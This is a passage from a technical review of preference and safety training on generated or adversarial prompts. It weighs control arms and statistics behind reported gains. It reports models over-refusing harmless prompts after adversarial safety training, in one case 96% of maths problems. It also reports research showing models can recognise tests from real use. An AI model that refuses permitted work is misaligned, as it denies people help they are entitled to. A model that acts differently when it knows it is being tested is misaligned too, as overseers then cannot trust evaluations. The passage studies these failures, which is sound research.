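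The control arm used the same number of plain harmless prompts. Two other versions alternated the adversarial prompts with an equal number of look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that use role-play and other features of adversarial prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Training prompts | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
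|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts (control) | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest adversarial half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random adversarial half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Training on adversarial prompts alone made the policy refuse about four-fifths of the look-alikes and a third of the plain harmless prompts. Refusals rose less in the control arm, so additional training by itself explains little of this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused even more. Its refusal rate on look-alikes rose from 14.3% to 90.0% after training on the hardest half, but was 66.2% when the training also included look-alikes.

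In the mixed runs, targeting the hardest prompts instead of choosing at random lowered attack success by 2.8 points but raised refusals of harmless look-alikes by 19 points. The policy may have become more cautious overall without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

How much this matters depends on how often users send each kind of prompt. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 role-play prompts are harmful and the rates in the table apply. Training on the hardest half alone would prevent about two harmful responses and add about 600 refusals of harmless requests. Training on look-alikes as well would prevent about one harmful response and add about 260 refusals. A developer might accept this trade-off if one harmful response could do serious damage, but it would be a bad one for a storytelling app.

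### Why look-alikes help more than ordinary harmless prompts

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless wording in harmful training prompts. If a model is trained to refuse requests for help with a fake testimonial video, it may also learn to refuse harmless requests that mention creating a video.

To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions in three steps, making them less similar to the original each time. After safety training that included some harmless data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 71% of the most similar versions and 45% of the least similar. Before training, it had refused 4% and 2%. The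 model refused less often as the wording moved further from the training prompts, which supports the idea that it had linked refusal to their wording.

Xue and colleagues then compared 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful ones with about 22,000 harmless general instructions from Alpaca as training data. The table shows percentages for the same Llama model, which initially complied with most harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that models often refuse.

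| Measure | Before safety training | With 22,000 general instructions | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Typical chatbot queries refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Attack success, SorryBench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched prompts worked much better with about one-ninetieth of the data. However, attacks succeeded somewhat more often with them, and the policy still refused far more harmless requests than before safety training. Refusing 96% of mathematics problems is extreme, and a different balance between refusals and helpful answers in training might have avoided it. Qwen2.5-7B refused 30% of the same problems with the general instructions and none with the matched prompts. The program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot",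 so it could have misclassified some responses.

Both experiments suggest that harmless data works best when it resembles the adversarial prompts. AdvGame's benign seeds have a similar purpose, because the generator rewrites them to look harmful.

### Can models recognize artificial prompts?

A policy could also apply a learned behavior too narrowly, only on prompts that look artificial. For example, it might check its facts carefully when a request is long, orderly and full of explicit requirements, as many generated prompts are, but carelessly when a user types a short question with a spelling mistake.

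Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, provides indirect evidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study of nine leading models, in which the best scored 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts and 0.95 on those where a model worked as an agent. It also says that developers have since documented such awareness in the reports they publish with new models. Scores depend on how the question is worded, and one fixed set of questions underestimated the ability by up to 0.08.

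Models can also represent the difference internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probes separated test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models had developed this distinction without being explicitly trained to make it.

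A prompt's style may help a model recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists multiple-choice formats and stiff, formal questions among the features that can reveal one. It compares prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These prompts differ in subject as well as style, so a model could tell them apart just by recognizing mathematics.

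The UK's AI Security Institute tried to separate such clues from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how researchers summarized tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ran them in a test environment. Comparing these runs with the original records can show whether a model reacts to the task or to its surroundings. The institute notes that models' suspicion that they are being tested may sometimes be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use.

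These studies show that models can often distinguish tests from real use, but it remains a conjecture that preference training on generated prompts teaches a policy to behave differently on users' prompts. Language Self-Play's lower win rate on Koala, after training on its own orderly prompts, is consistent with this conjecture but has other possible explanations. A direct experiment would train one policy on generated prompts and another on the same requests reworded in users' style, then compare them on real prompts.

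### Mixing in real prompts

In the earlier example, where unfamiliar prompts have twice the usual reward gap, their share of each round's set would approach 100% if every prompt were a rewrite. The share would level off at about 65% if original prompts made up 20% of the set, as in eva's basic version, and at 25% if they made up half.

Experiments have used very different ratios. In eva's online version, an equal mix did slightly better than the alternatives. Gupta and colleagues also used an equal mix, but their harmless half came from an existing collection of look-alikes, not from users.

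Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, used far more harmless data. Their method generates adversarial text for models that also accept images. They report a training mixture of 90% harmless conversations and 5% successful attacks, but don't say what made up the rest. Training lowered the success rate of unfamiliar attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 20.9% to 2.5%, and lowered the model's refusal rate on harmless test conversations from 2.5% to zero. But the harmless training and test conversations came from the same collection, so the model may have learned to recognize its style. All the reported refusal rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of only about 40 conversations.

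These results don't establish a best ratio, because the experiments differ in their tasks, training methods and sources of harmless data. A developer would have to try several ratios and measure failures on ordinary and hard prompts separately.

### Making generated prompts more realistic

A developer could also seed a rewriter with requests from usage logs, with the users' consent, which would bring in their subjects and phrasing. Repeated rewriting could still remove both, and logs underrepresent requests that users have learned not to make. None of the experiments above compares seeds from logs with seeds from other collections, so the benefit is unmeasured.

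Another option is a realism filter, which discards generated prompts that don't look like users' prompts. A reward model would be a poor filter. In *ExpertGenQA* (2025), a reward model rated synthetic questions much higher after GPT-4o reworded them to sound more human, even though their content hadn't changed. A filter that uses a reward model might therefore accept a naturally worded question that no user would ask.

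A classifier trained on equal numbers of generated and real prompts could give a more direct estimate. If it assigns a prompt a probability s of being real, then s/(1 − s) estimates the ratio of the prompt's frequency in real use to its frequency in the generator's output. This ratio would be the prompt's weight in training, so a prompt with s = 0.2 would get a weight of 0.25.

However, applying this correction fully would also undo the targeting. If hard prompts are half of the training set but 5% of use, they would get an average weight of 0.1 and ordinary prompts 1.9, which restores the mix found in use. Having the classifier compare hard generated prompts only with hard prompts from users would avoid this, because the correction would then adjust for differences in style and subject without reducing the share of hard prompts.

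### Testing on held-out user prompts

None of these remedies replaces testing on users' prompts that the generator has never been given as seeds. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their benchmark's prompts from unpublished WildChat conversations and checked that the benchmark didn't overlap with 20 common tests.

The test also needs a grader other than the reward model used in training. Chang and colleagues monitored their policy during training on Arena-Hard v2 prompts, which come from users, but they scored the responses with the same reward model that supplied the training signal. These scores could show whether the gains carried over to other prompts, but not whether the reward model was wrong on both the training prompts and the user prompts. For the final results they used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the hard prompts and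 from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

A small test can easily miss a loss on ordinary prompts. If targeted training raises the failure rate on these prompts from 4% to 6%, the difference measured with 500 independent prompts for each policy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the rise could look like chance. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,900 prompts for each policy, though testing both policies on the same prompts could reduce that number. By contrast, 50 prompts for each policy would usually be enough to detect the 25-point improvement on hard prompts in the opening example.

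## Whether the gains survive controlled comparisons

A large test can show that a policy improved, but not why. A policy trained on targeted prompts usually also gets more training, on more and harder prompts, often with help from a larger model. Any of these could raise its score even if the targeting contributed nothing. To separate these effects, researchers need control arms, which are comparison runs that differ from the tested method in only one respect.

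### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | Control arm that tests it |
|---|---|
| More training | Train for just as long on the original prompts |
| More prompts | Add the same number of prompts from the original source |
| Harder prompts in general | Use the same rewriter, but pick its seed prompts at random |
| A stronger model rewrites or labels | Give both arms the same rewriter and labeller |
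| Longer answers | Correct the scores for length, or compare models with equally long answers |
| Prompts that resemble the benchmark | Test on several benchmarks of different kinds |
| Best checkpoint picked on the test | Pick checkpoints on separate questions |
| Luck in training | Repeat every arm with several random seeds |

The most useful control for targeting is an arm with random seed prompts, because it keeps the amount of training, the number of prompts and the rewriter the same. No known study of generated prompts includes all eight controls. Several of these controls require additional training runs, and repeating every arm multiplies the number of runs.

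### Dividing up eva's gain

eva has more control arms than most methods. After one round of DPO, Gemma scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard. Ye and colleagues then gave copies of that model different second rounds.

| Second round of DPO | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 55.01 | 8.66 |
| Original prompts selected by reward gap, no rewriting | 55.3 | 54.22 | 8.69 |
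| Rewritten prompts, seeds picked at random | 57.5 | 53.43 | 8.71 |
| Rewritten prompts, seeds picked by reward gap (eva) | 60.1 | 55.35 | 8.90 |
| New human prompts | 59.8 | 55.74 | 8.64 |

The full gain on Arena-Hard is 8.5 points: rewriting randomly chosen seed prompts accounts for 5.9, and targeting adds 2.6. The 5.9 points could come from further training, additional prompts, greater difficulty or the rewriter's help, and these runs can't separate those causes.

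Selecting prompts without rewriting them gained 3.7 points, and rewriting the selected prompts added another 4.8. The selection run seems to have trained only on the chosen quarter of the prompts, so it may understate the gain from selection. Ye and colleagues give no score for the obvious comparison, a second round on all the original prompts. They report that longer training on a fixed set did not match eva, but they show this only as a line on a graph.

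The run with new human prompts tests whether a developer who can get more human prompts needs eva at all. With DPO, eva's advantage was only 0.3 points. It was larger with the other three offline algorithms, at 1.2 points with SPPO, 3.1 with ORPO and 6.1 with SimPO.

That comparison also depends on how many prompts each round uses. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts, so a run that used them all in the first round had no new human prompts left for later rounds.

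| Prompts per round | After one round | After a second round on new human prompts | After a second round with eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51.6 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| 20,000 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 59.5 |
| 60,000 | 58.9 | – | 59.6 |

With 20,000 prompts per round, eva's lead over human prompts grows from 0.3 points to 12.5, but only because the human-prompt run fell below its own starting point. More good prompts shouldn't normally lower the score. Ye and colleagues note they did not search extensively for the best training settings, so the human-prompt run may have had bad ones. The last row suggests eva's gain depends on human prompts being scarce. After a first round on all 60,000 human prompts, one round of eva added only 0.7 points, although a second round raised the score to 61.9.

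### How much could be chance?

If each question counts as a win or a loss, an Arena-Hard score near 60 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 points. The difference between two models tested on separate sets of 500 questions would have a standard error of about 3.1 points. eva's full gain of 8.5 points is 2.7 times that, so luck with the questions is unlikely to explain it. The 2.6-point gain from targeting is less than one standard error.

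This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because all the models answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Only questions on which the two models get different verdicts affect the difference. If d is the share of such questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d ÷ 500), which is 2.0 points if the verdicts differ on 20% of the questions. A difference of 2.6 points would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the verdicts differed on no more than about 9%. Two separately trained models probably disagree more often than that, but the published totals don't show how often they do.

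Ye and colleagues report one seed and one score for each arm, so even a paired test would show only that these two trained models differ. With new random seeds, the rewriter would produce different prompts, the policy would sample different responses, and the gap might shrink or grow.

Other results from the same experiments give conflicting hints about the size of this noise. Weighting prompts by the variance of their rewards scored 5.3 points below the default reward gap. Ye and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two signals, so the difference may come from the runs using different prompts. But if much of it is luck, a difference of 2.6 points could be too. The three versions of the reward gap, however, scored within 0.1 points of each other in separate runs. Scores would rarely be that close if repeated runs typically varied by two points or more, though the three versions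 probably chose many of the same prompts.

Targeted seeds also beat random seeds by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 0.19 on MT-Bench, so the advantage is less likely to come from a quirk of Arena-Hard's questions. Luck in training could still explain it, because all three comparisons use the same pair of models.

### Longer answers and other benchmarks

Ye and colleagues list the average answer length of the 16 models in the runs with 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000 prompts per round, including the untrained model. Across these models, the correlation between length and Arena-Hard score is 0.93. Training could improve answers and lengthen them at the same time, so this doesn't prove that the judge rewarded length. The correlation also falls to about 0.4 among the 11 models with the longest answers.

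Answer length can't explain much of the difference between eva and new human prompts, since eva's answers were only 2% longer. No answer length is published for the run with random seeds, but eva's lead over that run on length-corrected AlpacaEval suggests that longer answers don't fully explain its advantage.

On the same benchmark, eva's length-corrected score rose 0.34 points from its starting point, well within the standard error of about 1.8 points for 805 questions. Rewriting random seeds lowered the score. On six tests with mostly factual or reasoning questions, no score changed by more than about 0.6 points. MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions, rose from 52.63 to 53.03, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 34.76 to 34.15. The DPO version of eva therefore improved answers to hard user questions, as judged by GPT-4, but not knowledge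 or reasoning in general.

### Six times as many human prompts

For the online version, the main control is ordinary RLOO with far more human prompts.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 10,000 human prompts | 52.6 | 54.23 |
| RLOO with eva, 10,000 prompts in total | 57.3 | 55.02 |
| RLOO with eva, 20,000 in total | 60.5 | 57.10 |
| RLOO with eva, 30,000 in total | 62.4 | 61.04 |
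| RLOO, 60,000 human prompts | 62.7 | 62.91 |

All of eva's prompts came from the same 10,000 human prompts, yet it nearly matched training on six times as much human data, with half as many training prompts. This is the best evidence that the complete method is useful in practice. It also shows that eva can substitute for additional human prompts but doesn't outperform a large supply of them.

The online runs don't show how much targeting adds, because none of them rewrote randomly chosen seed prompts. There was also no run with 30,000 human prompts to match eva's longest run. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of prompts, such a run would score about 58.8, 3.6 points below eva. That estimate relies on two data points and an assumed curve.

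### Better labels or better targeting?

Ye and colleagues also report that eva gains more when the reward model is better. With SPPO, replacing a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the Arena-Hard score from 58.9 to 60.2. They think this shows that eva makes good use of more accurate signals.

In eva, the reward model chooses the seeds and labels the responses that the policy learns from. Better labels would probably help a policy trained on ordinary prompts too. Separating the effect of better labels from that of better seed selection would require a run with the larger reward model and no eva, or one that uses the larger model only to choose seeds. The published results include neither run.

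### Freezing the generator

When reinforcement learning trains the generator, the natural control is an untrained generator. If the policy improves as much with it, training the generator adds nothing. In R-Zero, questions from an untrained generator produced part of the improvement in mathematics. In SCOPE, the policy improved much less when Kwan and colleagues froze the generator.

Chen and colleagues ran a fuller version of this test for Self-Questioning Language Models. They varied how often they updated the generator, and they trained each version three times. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard deviations across the runs.

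| Generator updates | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Never | 93.4 ± 2.5 | 56.3 ± 2.3 | 34.3 ± 2.2 |
| Every 10 steps | 95.1 ± 1.2 | 54.6 ± 0.5 | 32.4 ± 1.4 |
| Every 5 steps | 94.8 ± 0.9 | 60.0 ± 1.0 | 39.1 ± 1.9 |
| Every step | 93.7 ± 1.9 | 55.6 ± 5.1 | 37.5 ± 5.0 |

Compared with updating the generator every five steps, never updating it still gave the policy 91% of the gain on multiplication, 77% on linear equations and 32% on programming. The updates added 1.4, 3.7 and 4.8 points, respectively.

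These gains are probably overestimates. Chen and colleagues recommend updating the generator every five steps because that schedule worked well across the same three tests. On linear equations, the other two schedules did slightly worse than not updating it at all. Averaged over all three schedules, training the generator added 1.1 points on multiplication, 0.4 on linear equations and 2.0 on programming.

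The generator in the control isn't completely frozen either. It shares its weights with the policy, so it presumably still changes as the policy learns, even when it gets no updates of its own. A separate generator with fixed weights might do worse, which would make the benefit of training the generator look larger.

Chen and colleagues also compared online questions with 6,400 questions written before training, enough for 100 steps of 64 questions each. The prepared questions were less varied and led to worse results in arithmetic. However, the model wrote them 16 at a time, with instructions to range from easy to hard, while the online generator wrote one question per request. The generator without updates also wrote one question at a time, and its policy came within 1.7 points of the best schedule's score on multiplication. The batch method may therefore explain more of the loss than the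 lack of feedback from the policy.

### Explorer-Zero

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Self-RedTeam's) extends generator training to agents, which complete tasks by taking many actions in a simulated environment. The experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments; and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate apps for shopping, music and messages.

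The generator explores the environment, outputs a task and then carries it out, and a program saves the final state. In one example, the generator took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and put it back. The policy starts from the same initial state with only the instruction "Cool a plate and put it in a cabinet", and succeeds if it reaches the saved final state. Every task is therefore possible, as in the robotics version of asymmetric self-play. The generator can also mark subtasks, such as cooling the plate, and a policy that fails the whole task earns credit for the share of subtasks it completed.

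The table shows success rates in percent. The policies are 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and a 30-billion-parameter one for AppWorld.

| Training | Generator | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted for agents | Trained | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | Frozen | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | Trained | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
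| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | – | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |

Explorer-Zero beat Self-Challenging, an earlier method with a frozen generator, by 18.7, 7.2 and 7.7 points in the three environments. But the methods also differ in other ways, because Self-Challenging's generator writes a program to check each task and its policy gets no credit for subtasks. R-Zero, which trains its generator, did worse than Self-Challenging in all three environments, by 42 points in ALFWorld. The adapted version of R-Zero treats the most common final state among the policy's attempts as correct, so a reliable check on success seems to matter more here than a generator that learns.

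Another experiment casts further doubt on the benefit of training the generator. When Liu and colleagues removed the subtasks but kept the trained generator and the saved final states, success fell to 24.7% in ScienceWorld and 45.8% in AppWorld, both below the frozen baseline. In ALFWorld, the reduced version scored 65.7% on a different set of test tasks, about the same as the baseline's 66.4%. Explorer-Zero's lead over the frozen generator therefore seems to depend on the subtasks. Liu and colleagues did not test their method with an untrained generator, which would have isolated the effect of the training.

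The generator's reward is also only partly about the policy's weaknesses. It has three parts:

reward = (1 − |2p − 1|) + 0.3 × number of subtasks + 0.3 × number of different action types

The first part applies R-Zero's difficulty rule to the success rate p and cannot exceed 1. A valid task with three subtasks and five types of action earns 2.4 from the other two parts, even if the policy always solves it. The generator could therefore earn more by making tasks long and varied than by matching their difficulty to the policy's level.

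The generator's instructions may also bring its tasks closer to the benchmarks. In ScienceWorld, they require each task to begin with "First, focus on" and the name of an object, which presumably matches the wording of the benchmark's own tasks. Training on self-generated tasks before human-written ones seemed to help, raising the final ScienceWorld score from 49.6 to 63.3, but longer training on human tasks might have closed some of the gap. The policy with the higher score had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human tasks, while the comparison policy apparently had only the 150.

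Liu and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over four attempts at each test task. The standard deviations measure how much one trained policy's results vary between attempts. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Accuracy goes up and down between checkpoints, so the highest of several test scores is partly luck. If a model doesn't improve at all, but its measured accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten independent measurements will be about 3 points above its true accuracy on average.

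Chen and colleagues report the best test accuracy over 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. The untrained model has only one checkpoint, so the reported gains over it are probably somewhat inflated. Comparisons between two trained models are less affected because both benefit from picking the best checkpoint, but the one with more erratic results benefits more. Two of the three tests are also small, so their scores vary more by chance.

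Choosing a round can matter even more than choosing a checkpoint within it. Li and colleagues compared R-Quest with other methods over five rounds, using the round in which each method had its highest benchmark average. This leaves out R-Zero's decline after its third round. A developer without a labelled test for the task can't know to stop training after round three. Choosing the round on a separate set of questions would make the comparison fairer, but the method would then need some trusted answers.

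### One family of models

Most of these experiments use Qwen models, and some studies have found that Qwen base models improve at mathematics even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Chen and colleagues cite one paper on the subject, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), for its use of random rewards. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score, a higher score after self-play is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the generated questions.

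Comparing a trained generator with a frozen one on the same model avoids part of this problem, since both policies can benefit from whatever the training brings out. Results from other model families also help, because eva's policy was Gemma and Self-Questioning also worked on two Llama models. On Codeforces, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.1% to 38.2%, a larger gain than Qwen's, and Llama-3.2-3B rose from 21.1% to 24.3%. Chen and colleagues did not report Llama runs without generator updates, so the effect of training the generator is known only for Qwen.

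### Replications and negative results

No one is known to have independently replicated eva's control arms. Most repeat tests of other methods come from teams that use them as baselines for their own, and they have less reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. R-Diverse lost most of its advantage over R-Zero when Li and colleagues rebuilt it, and Self-RedTeam's Llama results were worse when Paulus and colleagues trained the model. The *R-Diverse* team, however, reproduced both R-Zero's early gains and their later decline.

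Several studies also contain negative results. Language Self-Play did no better than ordinary GRPO on an existing set of instructions. SOAR's improvement reward had no advantage over a difficulty reward on OlympiadBench. In Self-Questioning, updating the generator every ten steps gave worse results on two of the three tests than never updating it.

### What the control arms attribute to targeting

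The table lists the closest available control for each study. Each gain is the difference between the tested method and its control, in percentage points. The tests differ too much to compare gains across rows.

| Study | Control arm | Gain attributable to targeting | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| eva with DPO (Ye and colleagues) | Same rewriter, random seeds | 2.6 on Arena-Hard | One training run per arm |
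| SwS (Liang and colleagues) | Existing problems picked at random | Higher accuracy | Tested selection of existing problems, not new ones |
| Self-Questioning (Chen and colleagues) | Generator never updated | 1.4, 3.7 and 4.8 on three tests | Update schedule and checkpoints chosen on the tests |
| SCOPE (Kwan and colleagues) | Generator frozen after one round | 2.6 over two further rounds | The frozen generator had already learned for a round |
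| SOAR (Sundaram and colleagues) | Generator rewarded for difficulty | 5.0 on MATH, 1.6 on HARP | No repetition penalty in the control |
| Explorer-Zero (Liu and colleagues) | A different method with a frozen generator | Cannot be separated | Subtasks, method of checking |
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | Frozen generator | 8.1 fewer successful attacks per 100 on WildJailbreak, 0.4 on HarmBench | Only one policy tested |
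| People writing questions (Kaushik and colleagues) | Random assignment to write without a model | 9.2 higher on adversarial tests, 2.7 lower on ordinary ones | Bonus pay for fooling the model |
| People writing statements over 20 rounds (Wallace, Williams and colleagues) | Writing without a model | About 5 on familiar passages, none on others | No random assignment reported |
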